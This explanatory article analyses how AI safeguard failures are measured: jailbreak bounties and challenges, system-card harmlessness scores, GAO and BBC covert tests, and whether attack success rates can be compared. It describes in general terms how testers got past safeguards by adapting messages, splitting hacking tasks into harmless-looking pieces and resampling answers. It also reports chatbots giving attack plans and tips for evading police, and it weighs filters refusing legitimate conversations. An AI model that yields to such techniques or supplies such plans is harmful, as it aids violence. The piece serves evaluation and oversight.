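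With 10,000 prompts, chance would move the 4.4% by only about 0.4 points either way for new attacks on the same ten questions. The effective sample is much smaller for other questions about chemical weapons, as the wide variation between questions in the bounty suggests. No single method of altering the prompts worked on all ten questions, so a few percent of attempts can succeed even when there is no universal attack.

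The new filters raised the share of refused conversations on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. As with graders, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations seek help with chemical weapons and that the filters catch 95 of them. If the filters also refuse 0.38% of the legitimate conversations, they block about 3,800 of those, or 40 for each harmful conversation they stop. At the prototype's rate, they would block more than 4,600 legitimate conversations for each harmful one.

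### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* describes a demonstration with eight levels, all about chemical weapons, and an invitation to beat them all with a single attack. The first person passed all eight levels within six days. By then, according to The Decoder, participants had sent about 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours, and nobody had found a universal attack.

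In the online summary's final count, four of 339 active participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal attack. The rate per person is therefore 1.2% for passing every level (exact 95% interval 0.3% to 3.0%) and 0.3% for a universal attack (0.01% to 1.6%). The rate of universal attacks per message is roughly one in 300,000, which sounds far more reassuring than one person in 339, although both describe the same event.

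The bug bounty's result of no universal attacks among 183 people is consistent with the challenge's one among 339, because a single underlying rate could easily produce both. The two tests also differed in their questions and incentives.

### Successes per query in the 2026 version

Developers can learn little from a count of zero or one about whether a new filter is better than the old one. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore used a lower threshold. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail of a model without safeguards. Because testers had spent more effort on some filters than others, the researchers divided the number of such attacks by the number of queries.

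The paper gives rates per thousand queries. The table converts them to rates per million and adds exact 95% intervals that treat the queries as independent.

| Filter system | High-risk attacks | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer checked together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 | 0.038% |
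| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 | 0.050% |

The production version has the lowest rate, and Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the most robust system they tested, but the count alone is weak evidence for this. If the production version and the rebuilt 2025 design were equally robust, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the production version about 15% of the time. One more success would have doubled its rate and put it above the two systems in the middle.

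The systems also protected different Claude models. Before testing the last two systems, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with their rubrics, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Better-informed and better-paid testers should find more attacks per query, so these changes probably make the later filters look worse than they would have under the old rules.

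Cunningham and colleagues limited the denominator to queries from users whom the filters had blocked more than 5% of the time, because others might have been using the free access for ordinary work. Including harmless queries would have lowered the rate without improving the filters. For example, another 198,000 harmless queries would have halved the production version's rate.

The study also reports that testers spent an estimated 1,736 combined hours on the production version and found one high-risk attack. The person who found it took 30 hours. The first figure helps a developer decide how much testing to pay for. The second is closer to the time a talented attacker might need, but it can't be used as an estimate for attackers in general because it comes only from someone who succeeded.

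The newer filters did better by the stricter standard, which requires an attack to get all eight questions answered. Testers found four universal attacks on the rebuilt 2025 design, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. They found one on the system that checks request and answer together, after 100 hours, and none on the two-stage or production versions.

The share of traffic refused fell from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported to 0.05% for the production version. In the earlier example of a million conversations, that is 500 refusals, or about four innocent users refused for each harmful request stopped. The new designs account for a small part of the fall, because the rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073%.

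A bounty result applies only to the people who took part, even when they find no universal attack. The 569,000 queries in the bounty produced no universal attacks on the two-stage version, but expert testers outside the programme did find some. Cunningham and colleagues say that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

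## The rates that developers publish about their own models

Developers' system cards also report a simpler kind of test than a bounty, in which the company sends its new model a private set of harmful requests and publishes the share of answers it judged safe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives the same model two such scores, 94.67% and 99.53%. Neither is a rate for explosives, drugs or chemical weapons. Anthropic upgraded both models on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so these scores describe the previous version.

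### How a model scores "99.53% harmless"

Anthropic sorts the uses it prohibits into 16 policy areas and tests prompts from all of them in seven languages, including English, Arabic and Korean. The harmless response rate is the share of prompts for which the model's answer did not facilitate the requested harm. Both refusals and safe redirections count as harmless, so the compliance rate is 100% minus the harmless response rate. Anthropic measures over-refusal with a second set of prompts that are sensitive but legitimate.

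| Model | Harmless answers, API | Harmless answers, Claude.ai | Legitimate requests refused, API | Legitimate requests refused, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (±0.73) | 99.53% (±0.08) | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% (±0.16) | 98.54% (±0.14) | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (±0.15) | 99.20% (±0.07) | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% (±0.21) | 99.54% (±0.07) | 0.01% | 0.59% |
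| Mythos 5 | 97.09% (±0.20) | Not offered there | 0.03% | Not offered there |

Anthropic measured the API score without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. For the Claude.ai score, it added a near-final version of its consumer app's system prompt, which includes safety instructions. With this prompt, Fable 5.1's compliance rate fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, a factor of about 11, while refusals of legitimate requests rose from zero to 0.34%.

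Anthropic ran both tests without the real-time filters and monitoring it adds in production, so even the higher score doesn't reflect all the safeguards on Claude.ai. The lower score is the baseline for an app that a company builds on the API without writing safety instructions, before any filters Anthropic applies.

The 5.33% also depends on the grading, which Anthropic calls deliberately conservative. In Anthropic's example, the model declined to name an injection dose but then explained how to make an injection safer. The grader counted that answer as a failure, along with many others that discouraged drug use. The rate would be lower if the grader had counted only answers that help someone do harm.

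### One average for 16 policy areas

The overall score is an average:

overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₆r₁₆

Each r is the rate in one policy area, and each w is that area's share of the prompts. The card doesn't list the shares. If they are equal, a change in one area's rate changes the overall score by a sixteenth as much.

An overall score can hide a large change in one area. Fable 5.1's API score is 1.67 percentage points below that of Opus 5, and Anthropic attributes most of the gap to illegal substances. If every area had the same number of prompts, Fable 5.1's harmless rate for illegal substances must have been at least 13 points lower than Opus 5's. If illegal substances made up a fifth of the prompts, a difference of about four points in that area would be enough to explain most of the gap. Readers can't tell which estimate is closer to the actual difference.

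Failure rates can vary widely between areas, as they did for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published the model's *System Card* (2026) in April, and *Section 8*, an online summary of the card's appendix, gives an overall harmless rate of 97.84%. The model failed on more than 25% of prompts about illegal and controlled substances, a new category in that test, compared with under 5% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. If the test had 16 categories of equal size, this one would account for over 70% of all failures, and the other 15 would have an average failure rate of at most about 0.6%.

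The same dilution affects subjects that are more dangerous. Suppose chemical weapons are one of 16 equally weighted areas, and a new model's compliance rate there rises from 0% to 10%. The overall score would fall by about 0.6 points, which is less than Fable 5.1's margin of error. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Readers would therefore learn much more about the danger from a separate rate for those requests than from the average.

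Anthropic reports results for some areas separately when it tests whole conversations. Its policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user over several turns. The appropriate response rate is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored lower than Mythos 5 in conversations about biological weapons. Adding the Claude.ai system prompt narrowed the gap.

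| | Single requests | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Harmless response rate | Appropriate response rate |
| Unit of analysis | One answer | One whole conversation |
| Number tested | Not given with the results | Given for influence operations (160), not for biological weapons |
| Filters and monitoring | Off | Off |
| Grader | Not named; "deliberately conservative" | Not named; has a rubric for each risk area |
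| Results by subject | One average for 16 areas, with a margin of error | Separate rates, including one for biological weapons |

Some of the missing details may be in the Claude Opus 5 card, to which Anthropic refers readers for much of the method.

The two metrics can differ widely for the same model. On child safety, Fable 5.1's API score is 99.90% for single requests and 84% for conversations. The lower conversation score is unsurprising, because the simulated user keeps pressing the model and one bad reply fails the whole conversation. Anthropic warns against comparing conversation scores across subjects, because each subject has its own rubric.

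### Estimating the number of answers

Readers can sometimes work out roughly how many answers lie behind a percentage. If a margin m is an ordinary 95% margin for independent answers and r is the rate, then

n ≈ 1.96² × r(1 − r) ÷ m²

For Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, Anthropic reported in 2025 harmless rates of 98.45% (±0.46%) in standard mode and 99.06% (±0.36%) with extended reasoning. The formula gives similar totals for the two modes, about 2,770 and 2,760 answers respectively, as one would expect if both received the same prompts.

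For the models in the 2026 table, the API margins imply about 26,000 answers for Fable 5, 27,000 for Mythos 5, and 53,000 to 55,000 for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic combines the results with and without extended reasoning when a model offers both modes, which likely explains why the counts for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 are about double the others.

Fable 5.1 doesn't fit the pattern. Its margin of ±0.73 points implies only about 3,600 answers, whereas 27,000 answers would give about ±0.27. Anthropic may have used a smaller sample for this model or calculated the margin differently.

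Other evidence gives a reason for caution about all these estimates. *Section 8* reports that the standard test for Mythos Preview uses 5,000 prompts per category, which would total 80,000 for 16 categories. Either the test changed within a few months or the margins don't come from the simple formula.

Translation adds another uncertainty. If Anthropic translates each prompt into all seven languages, 27,000 answers could come from fewer than 4,000 different prompts, and a model that refuses a request in French will probably refuse it in Russian too. If the correlation between the seven answers is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 4, so the true margin of error would be twice as wide as the simple formula gives. A developer could resolve these uncertainties by publishing the number of prompts, languages and answers.

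### Claude 2 and the missing count

A developer can publish exact counts and still leave the underlying rate uncertain. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that, on 328 prompts held out from training, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases. Kaur points out that this is a rate of 1.2%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

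Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of those were harmful. In one of the four cases, according to the model card, the attack worked in about half of the answers. The rate per answer is closer to what users would experience than the rate per prompt, but readers can't calculate it from the card.

Setting limits on the rate requires an assumption about how Anthropic counted cases. If a prompt counted as a case when at least one of its five answers was harmful, between 4 and 20 answers were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.22%. If Anthropic instead judged each prompt by the average of its five answers, a prompt with one harmful answer might not have counted, and the true rate could be higher than 1.22%.

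Comparing answers with a standard refusal is also a problem, because an answer can be slightly more harmful than a refusal without giving useful instructions. Even a complete count would therefore not have measured harmful help.

Still, the Claude 2 card was unusually open. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. That result was probably the Claude 2 figure, since the card was among the nine. Nine documents are a small sample, and Kaur plans to publish the full review separately. Anthropic gives margins of error for its newer single-request scores, which is better than giving only a percentage, but it doesn't give the counts.

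### New prompts and broken trends

Developers have good reasons to change their tests. For Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic added policy areas and replaced a small share of the prompts to keep up with its changing usage policy. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated one of the conversation tests because threats and attackers' behaviour change.

Another reason is that newer models score close to the maximum on the old prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 99.2% on the standard harmful requests, which left less than one percentage point for a better model to gain. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic introduced experimental, harder sets of both harmful and legitimate requests.

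A change of test can look like a change in the model. In an invented example, a model complies with 1% of an old set of prompts. The developer adds harder ones, and the same model complies with 4% of the new set. Its successor complies with 3%. Someone who compares the two system cards sees the compliance rate triple from 1% to 3%, although the new model is safer on identical prompts. The change has two parts:

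effect of the new test = old model on new prompts − old model on old prompts

effect of the new model = new model on new prompts − old model on new prompts

Here the new test raises the published rate by three points, and the new model lowers it by one. The developer has to run the old model on the new prompts to separate the two effects.

In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic includes new scores for four earlier models and warns that they differ from the scores in previous cards because of "routine evaluation updates". Comparisons within the card are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between cards. Fable 5.1's API score is 2.4 points lower than Mythos 5's, with a margin of about 0.8, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance.

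Fable 5.1's 94.67% is not directly comparable with the 98.76% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.1 in 2025, so the two figures do not show that the compliance rate quadrupled. The earlier test was only in English, used other prompts and came before Anthropic added its category for illegal substances, where much of Fable 5.1's weakness lies.

Retesting old models can also mislead if the developer has added prompts that got past its last model's safeguards, because the new set is then biased against that model. A successor with just as many weaknesses, but different ones, would look safer. Keeping part of the set unchanged for several generations would help detect this, although models might eventually learn to refuse those particular prompts.

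Changes in grading can have the same effect as changes in prompts. When Anthropic replaced its conversation test for influence operations, it also began counting partial help as harmful. A model that behaved as before would score lower under the new rule.

OpenAI's system cards raise similar questions. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of one of these cards, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 97.1% on one of the company's tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking 99.8% and GPT-5.5 96.3%. He thought 99.8% was too high for a realistic test and complained that OpenAI didn't describe precisely what it was measuring. The failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7% between the last two models, but the importance of that rise depends on what the failures were.

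### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have strong reasons to keep their prompts private. A detailed request for a chemical weapon can itself reveal which substance or step matters. Published prompts can also end up in training data. An attacker who knew the whole set could look for subjects that it doesn't cover.

A developer could still describe the test by publishing a few harmless examples, the number of prompts in each subject and the grading rules. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the prompt set, a short code that changes if anyone edits a prompt, so that outsiders could verify that two models were given the same test. Kaur proposes that independent bodies maintain private sets and control access to them so that the prompts themselves can be checked.

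Keeping the counts secret is much harder to justify, because an attacker learns almost nothing more from "three harmful answers to 400 requests about toxins" than from "0.75%". Kaur argues that publishing the counts would take no extra work, since developers already have them when they calculate their rates.

One technical objection to publishing counts is that an overall score calculated as a weighted average may not equal any single count of harmful answers divided by a single total, but publishing the counts for each area solves this. A developer might worry that journalists would quote a count such as "1,400 harmful answers" without the denominator, but a percentage without its denominator also misleads people.

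Anthropic already publishes counts for some outside tests. The Fable 5.1 card's chapter on hacking describes a test in which Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to get useful information for 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries. It succeeded on two dual-use queries and no harmful ones. These counts are enough to calculate an exact 95% interval of 0% to 3.6% for the success rate on harmful queries, even though the card includes none of the queries.

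The same chapter shows that the number of successful attacks depends on who decides what counts as a success. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that one consisted of finding and fixing a vulnerability, which its policy allows. In the other 10, the testers had split a hacking task into harmless-looking pieces that the policy also allows. Four of those sessions eventually produced a working exploit, but only with help from a weaker model.

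The number of successes is therefore 11 if every candidate counts, four if a working exploit counts however the testers obtained it, or zero if Fable 5.1 had to produce the exploit alone. Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, and the company described the cases in enough detail for readers to disagree. If it had published only a percentage, readers would have had to accept its definition of success without knowing that the result depended on it.

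A developer that grades its own model has an interest in a good score. It writes the prompts, chooses the grader and the settings, and decides which results to highlight. It also risks looking worse than its competitors if it makes its test harder and they don't. Kaur treats independent evaluation as the only remedy for this conflict of interest, since better statistics can't remove it.

Self-reported results can still be candid. Anthropic's own card shows that Fable 5.1 had the lowest API score of the five models in the table and identifies the main area responsible. Anthropic could have published only the more flattering 99.53%. Unflattering results in a card are usually more convincing than flattering ones because the developer had less reason to publish them.

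### What reviewers want developers to report

Kaur offers a template for reporting a test that found no harmful answers. Developers complete it separately for each model and type of harm. Its main items are the number of independent trials, what counts as one trial, the number of harmful results, the number of answers per prompt and how strongly results from similar prompts are correlated. The developer should add an exact upper limit for the true rate and the smallest difference between models that the test could reliably detect.

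An entry for an imaginary model might state, without including hazardous information, that the developer sent 250 toxin requests in each of seven languages and collected one answer to each version. It might add that three of the 1,750 answers were harmful, all from two of the original requests. A reader could then calculate a rate per answer (0.17%) and a rate per request (0.8%), and see that the failures were concentrated.

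The template also includes a question about how well the test works on a model known to comply. Anthropic, for example, has "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack safeguards. If an attack fails on such a version, its failure on the finished product is not evidence of good safeguards. Kaur reports that developers routinely build these reference models but almost never publish test results for them.

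The attack's success rate on an acceptably safe model matters as well. Suppose that an expert's attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of

(1 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9

If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the factor is only 0.15 ÷ 0.1, or 1.5. A high attack success rate alone therefore doesn't make a test informative. The second rate is hard to estimate because someone first has to decide which models are acceptable. Kaur suggests reporting an upper limit when no estimate is available.

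Developers would also have to state how much evidence they need before they release a model. Kaur derives this amount from the harm each of the two possible mistakes would do. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as harmful as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, the test should lower the odds that it is unsafe from 1:1 to 1:100. If an unsafe model complies with 1% of requests and a safe one with 0.5%, this takes 915 prompts with no compliance. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it takes 9,204. People will disagree about the factor of 100, but publishing it would show what the developer assumed.

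The developer should choose the types of harm, the sampling plan and the criteria for release before seeing the results. Kaur recommends registering these choices in advance, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related complaint about Anthropic's assessment of biological capabilities. The scores rose, but the company decided that they hadn't reached its next threshold, and Mowshowitz wanted to know what score would have been high enough.

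Kaur considers the work of the UK AI Security Institute and the independent evaluator METR, along with Anthropic's safety policy, and finds that they deal more directly with whether safeguards work against new kinds of request than with sample size or how closely the prompts resemble real use. GovAI's proposed standard would add separate results for each type of biological risk.

Anthropic also brings in outside evaluators under a compliance framework that it wrote to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. These evaluators test versions of the model with and without its harmlessness training. If they ran the same private prompts on both versions and published the counts, readers would get the comparison with a compliant model that Kaur asks for.

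## Covert tests of public chatbots by the GAO and the BBC

Anthropic measured its harmless response rates with its production filters and monitoring switched off. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, tested four chatbots from ordinary customer accounts without telling the developers. The investigators therefore faced every safeguard in the products, including action against their accounts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, reports that all four chatbots gave information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. Three weeks later, the BBC published an investigation in which explosives specialists built a device from chatbot instructions and detonated it.

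### Four platforms and two scenarios

GAO chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok because they were the most used platforms in April 2026. After consulting experts, it settled on two scenarios: an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It assigned two platforms to each scenario at random and tested each platform once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). (ABC News dates the tests to April, while Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) puts them in May.)

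GAO labels the four platforms A to D without disclosing which company each letter stands for, so readers can't tell which two received the explosives scenario and gave bomb-making instructions. They also can't tell how those two would have responded to the grid scenario. ABC News begins its article by saying that the leading platforms were used to plan homemade bombs, but only two of the four were.

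Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, describes the procedure in more detail. The investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prewritten prompts drawn from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, but these failed on all four platforms. They then wrote each message in response to the platform's answers, using what GAO calls common techniques for bypassing safeguards. They planned to stop once a platform gave information that looked feasible, or after 24 working hours without any. Each test took less than 12 hours, although GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

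The investigators started with free accounts and later paid for three of the services to get higher usage limits. Raw Story reports that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, objected that a paid US account has a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. The Grok result therefore may not apply to free accounts, but it still applies to attackers willing to pay for a subscription.

Safeguards responded in every test, by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account. But the companies acted against the accounts too late to keep the information from the investigators. According to Brinsa, one company suspended the covert account after testing had ended, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, possibly by mistake. In a real plot, even a late response could help if the company alerted the police before the attack, but a test that stops once the chatbot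 has answered can't measure that protection. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

### How GAO checked the plans

GAO considered information viable if a person "would likely be able to carry out plans made with" it. The investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies. They located suggested materials, checked whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities, and visited suggested locations. They didn't build a device, and Brinsa notes that safety and time constraints prevented them from verifying every step.

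These checks can reveal problems that a grader who sees only the text can't discover, such as a shop that no longer sells a material or a location that doesn't match its description. But experts still had to judge whether the devices would have worked, and an expert can miss a fault that would show up only in practice.

### What four out of four establishes

GAO succeeded in all four of its tests, but each test was a campaign of many messages against one platform. If such campaigns succeeded only 40% of the time, four out of four would succeed about 2.6% of the time, so a rate much below 40% is implausible. The table gives exact intervals for different ways of counting. It also includes a count from OpenAI. Brinsa reports that OpenAI told GAO it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three fell short of its current policy.

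| What is counted | Successes | Total | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns against all four platforms | 4 | 4 | 40% to 100% |
| Campaigns about explosives | 2 | 2 | 16% to 100% |
| The campaign against any one platform | 1 | 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| ChatGPT responses that fell short of OpenAI's policy | 3 | 325 | 0.2% to 2.7% |

The intervals assume that the results in each row are independent. That assumption is doubtful even for the four campaigns, since the investigators probably learned from one platform what to try on the next.

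None of the first three rows gives a compliance rate for requests. The stopping rule ended each campaign at the first success, so a platform that would have complied with every later request looks the same as one that would have complied only once. GAO also doesn't report how many messages the investigators sent in each campaign.

Investigators like these probably needed less than 24 hours of work, on average, to succeed. If success were equally likely in every hour of work and took 24 hours on average, each campaign would have had about a 39% chance of succeeding within 12 hours, and the chance of all four doing so would have been only 2.4%. This is a rough estimate, because the platforms may have differed greatly and people improve with practice.

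OpenAI's figure and GAO's can both be right, even though OpenAI's count works out at only 0.9% of responses and GAO succeeded against every platform. Kaur counts an adaptive attack as one trial, so if the 325 responses came from a single campaign, they make up one successful trial. The criteria also differed, since OpenAI compared individual responses with its policy, while GAO assessed whether the information as a whole could support an attack.

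The three responses may have contained most of the important information, or the investigators may have assembled a plan from answers that OpenAI's policy allows individually, much as Trajectory Labs did with hacking tasks on Fable 5.1. In either case, a failure rate below 1% per response didn't stop a persistent user.

### One success and a low benchmark figure

A single verified success disproves the claim that nobody can get past a chatbot's safeguards. A benchmark can't restore that claim, because a model that complies with none of the test requests could still have a low but nonzero compliance rate.

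None of the four platforms complied with GAO's prewritten prompts, so a benchmark made up of those prompts would have given each a compliance rate of 0%. The same investigators then succeeded on all four within hours by adapting their messages to the replies.

The AI Security Leaderboard found no reliable attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, including for explosives. This doesn't contradict GAO's successes with Claude and ChatGPT. GAO probably tested older models, since it ran its tests in spring and Anthropic published Fable 5's system card in June. The leaderboard also left out adaptive attacks and set a much higher bar for success than GAO, which needed only one viable plan from each platform.

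A single success is very weak evidence of how often safeguards fail. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 independent messages. If the model complies with each at a rate of 1%, at least one success is almost certain. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance of at least one is 63%. Learning only that the tester succeeded therefore multiplies the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.1% by just 1.6. A developer comparing a new filter with the old one needs the numbers of attempts and successes, although one verified success is enough to show that a customer could get a viable plan.

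### The BBC's detonation

BBC journalists used publicly available techniques to obtain bomb-making instructions from chatbots in April 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *BBC Investigation*. The chatbots included versions of Grok and Gemini. El Folio's *La BBC fabrica una bomba con instrucciones de Gemini y Grok* (2026) reports that some lesser-known models also gave dangerous information. Gareth Collett, a former brigadier who led bomb disposal for the British Army, reviewed the instructions and judged that they could credibly produce a working device. A licensed specialist then built one and detonated it at a controlled site, where the blast cut in two a cardboard figure about a metre away.

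The BBC showed that at least one set of instructions was good enough for a specialist to make a working explosive. No other test described so far checked the correctness of an answer this thoroughly.

A beginner with the same text might have failed or been injured. Specialists can fill a gap or correct a mistake without noticing, and their licences may give them access to better materials and equipment. Testers could not responsibly settle this by asking beginners to build bombs, so evidence about beginners has to come from safer substitutes, such as having them write a plan for an expert to assess.

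The detonation also can't be attributed to a particular chatbot because, as Pritchard (2026) points out in *BBC Got Bomb Instructions From Grok and Gemini*, the BBC's report doesn't say whose plan the specialist built. Neither Faisal nor Antipov's (2026) *Grok и Gemini объяснили, как собрать бомбу (и как не попасться)* gives the exact versions tested or the number of tries.

The number of tries matters because journalists are more likely to publish an investigation that succeeds. If a team tested ten chatbots that each had a 20% chance of giving usable instructions, it would get at least one success 89% of the time. The BBC may also have given the specialist its most convincing set of instructions. Even if it picked the set at random, one working device out of one is compatible with as few as 2.5% of the sets working.

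Nor does a working explosive show that chatbots give correct instructions for other weapons, such as the biological ones in the NBC News tests.

### Newer versions

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Google told the BBC that the tested version of Gemini was no longer available and that the latest updates block known bypass techniques, according to bdnews24.com's *BBC safety probe finds AI chatbots give bomb-making instructions* (2026). The company behind Grok didn't respond to the BBC.

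Anthropic and OpenAI had both released newer models by the time GAO's report became public. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, told reporters that the technology can be dangerous "in its current state", according to ABC News. GAO tested versions from the spring, so its results support his claim about current technology only indirectly.

The BBC has better evidence about how long a fix lasts. It tried the same techniques again in August, and most of the models refused. In October, FAR.AI used similar public techniques and got detailed instructions from many models, again including versions of Grok and Gemini. The August result shows that developers had blocked particular techniques, but not that the models could resist similar ones.

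Google's claim about blocking known techniques has the same limit, since an attacker can look for a new one. Antipov notes that the investigation doesn't show that the December versions are vulnerable. FAR.AI's success makes it likely that some of them are, but only a new test could confirm it. If GAO repeated its tests with the same scenarios and 24-hour limit, and published how long it took to get past each platform's safeguards, readers could see whether attacks now take more work.

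### Whether public information makes the answers harmless

GAO accepts that the information it obtained wasn't new, but says the platforms combined existing information into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The companies objected that GAO had no control group to show whether a person with a search engine could have found the same material.

They are right that the tests don't measure uplift. For the same reason, the "weeks or months" estimate must be a judgement rather than a result of GAO's tests. A skilled researcher with a search engine might have needed only a few days.

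The objection is also strongest for explosives, because so much of their chemistry is already published. It would be weaker for chemical weapons whose production depends on details that are hard to find, so the GAO and BBC results are a poor guide to uplift for those weapons.

Public information can still take a lot of work to use. A person has to find the relevant pieces, reject the wrong ones and fit the rest together. A chatbot can do much of this and answer questions about any unclear step. Its answers can contain mistakes that a beginner wouldn't notice, but so can websites.

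Saving time can increase the number of people who finish a plan, even if the chatbot tells them nothing new. In an invented example, 1,000 people consider an attack. If 1% would persist through a month of research and 5% through a day, cutting the research from a month to a day raises the number who finish a plan from 10 to 50. Some of the additional 40 would probably give up later, when they had to obtain materials or build something. For a committed attacker, the gain may be modest. If research takes one month of a six-month project, reducing it to a day shortens the project by about a sixth.

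The answers may also help people avoid being caught. ABC News reports that both platforms in the explosives scenario suggested ways to avoid the attention of law enforcement, and Collett found similar advice in one of the BBC's answers. An expert comment in *Grok instructs users how to make chemical weapons*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that a different set of answers takes away "the mystery of lab work", widens the pool of people who might use chemical agents and makes those people less likely to be caught. This is an informed opinion about how people would behave, and nobody measured the effect.

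A controlled version of GAO's test could measure part of the advantage a chatbot gives over a search engine. GAO could randomly assign volunteers to use one or the other, give both groups the same number of hours, and have experts assess the plans without knowing which group wrote them. DualChem's comparison of people working with and without a model shows such a study is feasible. If 80% of the chatbot group and 40% of the search group produced a viable plan, the study would need only about 16 people per group, according to the formula for comparing two rates. Detecting a smaller advantage, such as 50% against 40%, would take about 300 per group.

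## When two rates can be compared

GAO needed only one viable plan from each platform to show that its safeguards could fail. Showing that one model is safer than another requires two rates and a reason to believe that they measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, studied when that belief is justified and concluded that many comparisons of published attack success rates, between models and between attacks, were unsound.

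### The rate and the quantity it estimates

They start with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients who take a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40% of those who get the standard treatment. These percentages describe the patients in the trial, but a doctor wants to know the survival rates among future patients, which the trial can only estimate. If the researchers had counted survival after two years for the new drug and after three years for the standard treatment, the comparison would be unfair even if both estimates were very precise.

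Testers use the compliance rate from one batch of answers to estimate how often a model would comply in a wider set of cases. Chouldechova and colleagues define that wider rate by its success criteria, its distribution of requests and its conditions. The success criteria specify which answers count as harmful help. The distribution specifies which requests matter and how common each one is. The conditions include what an attacker knows, can change and can spend. An actual test approximates the criteria with a grader and the distribution with a finite list of requests, and either approximation can be poor.

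Two rates are comparable if they meet two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities would be worth comparing if testers could measure them perfectly. A comparison fails this requirement if one model's rate counts a success in any of 50 tries and the other's is based on a single try.

The second requirement, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures what it is meant to. Chu and colleagues' requests about political activity did not meet this requirement. They reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but many of the requests asked whether the model *could* write campaign material. A model that said yes hadn't written any, so counting that answer as a policy breach was a mistake.

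Using the same procedure for both models doesn't guarantee that their rates can be compared. If a developer trains its next model on the test requests, repeating the test on that model no longer measures the same thing. Conversely, tests in English and French need different requests and perhaps different graders, but their rates can be comparable if testers apply the same criteria in both.

Comparisons between subjects are especially difficult because there is no standard way to make requests in two subjects equally hard to refuse. A model could comply more often in chemistry than in biology only because the chemistry requests looked more innocent. Chouldechova and colleagues consider such a comparison reasonable if both sets of requests represent what real users ask, since the rates then show where the model fails more often in practice.

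### One answer against 392

Their main example is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. The newer attack, which sampled answers under many different settings, had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for the older one. But the newer attack produced 392 answers to each request, and a separate model chose the most promising one for grading, while the older attack produced only one answer. By the formula for repeated attempts, a request with a 1% chance of success on each try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

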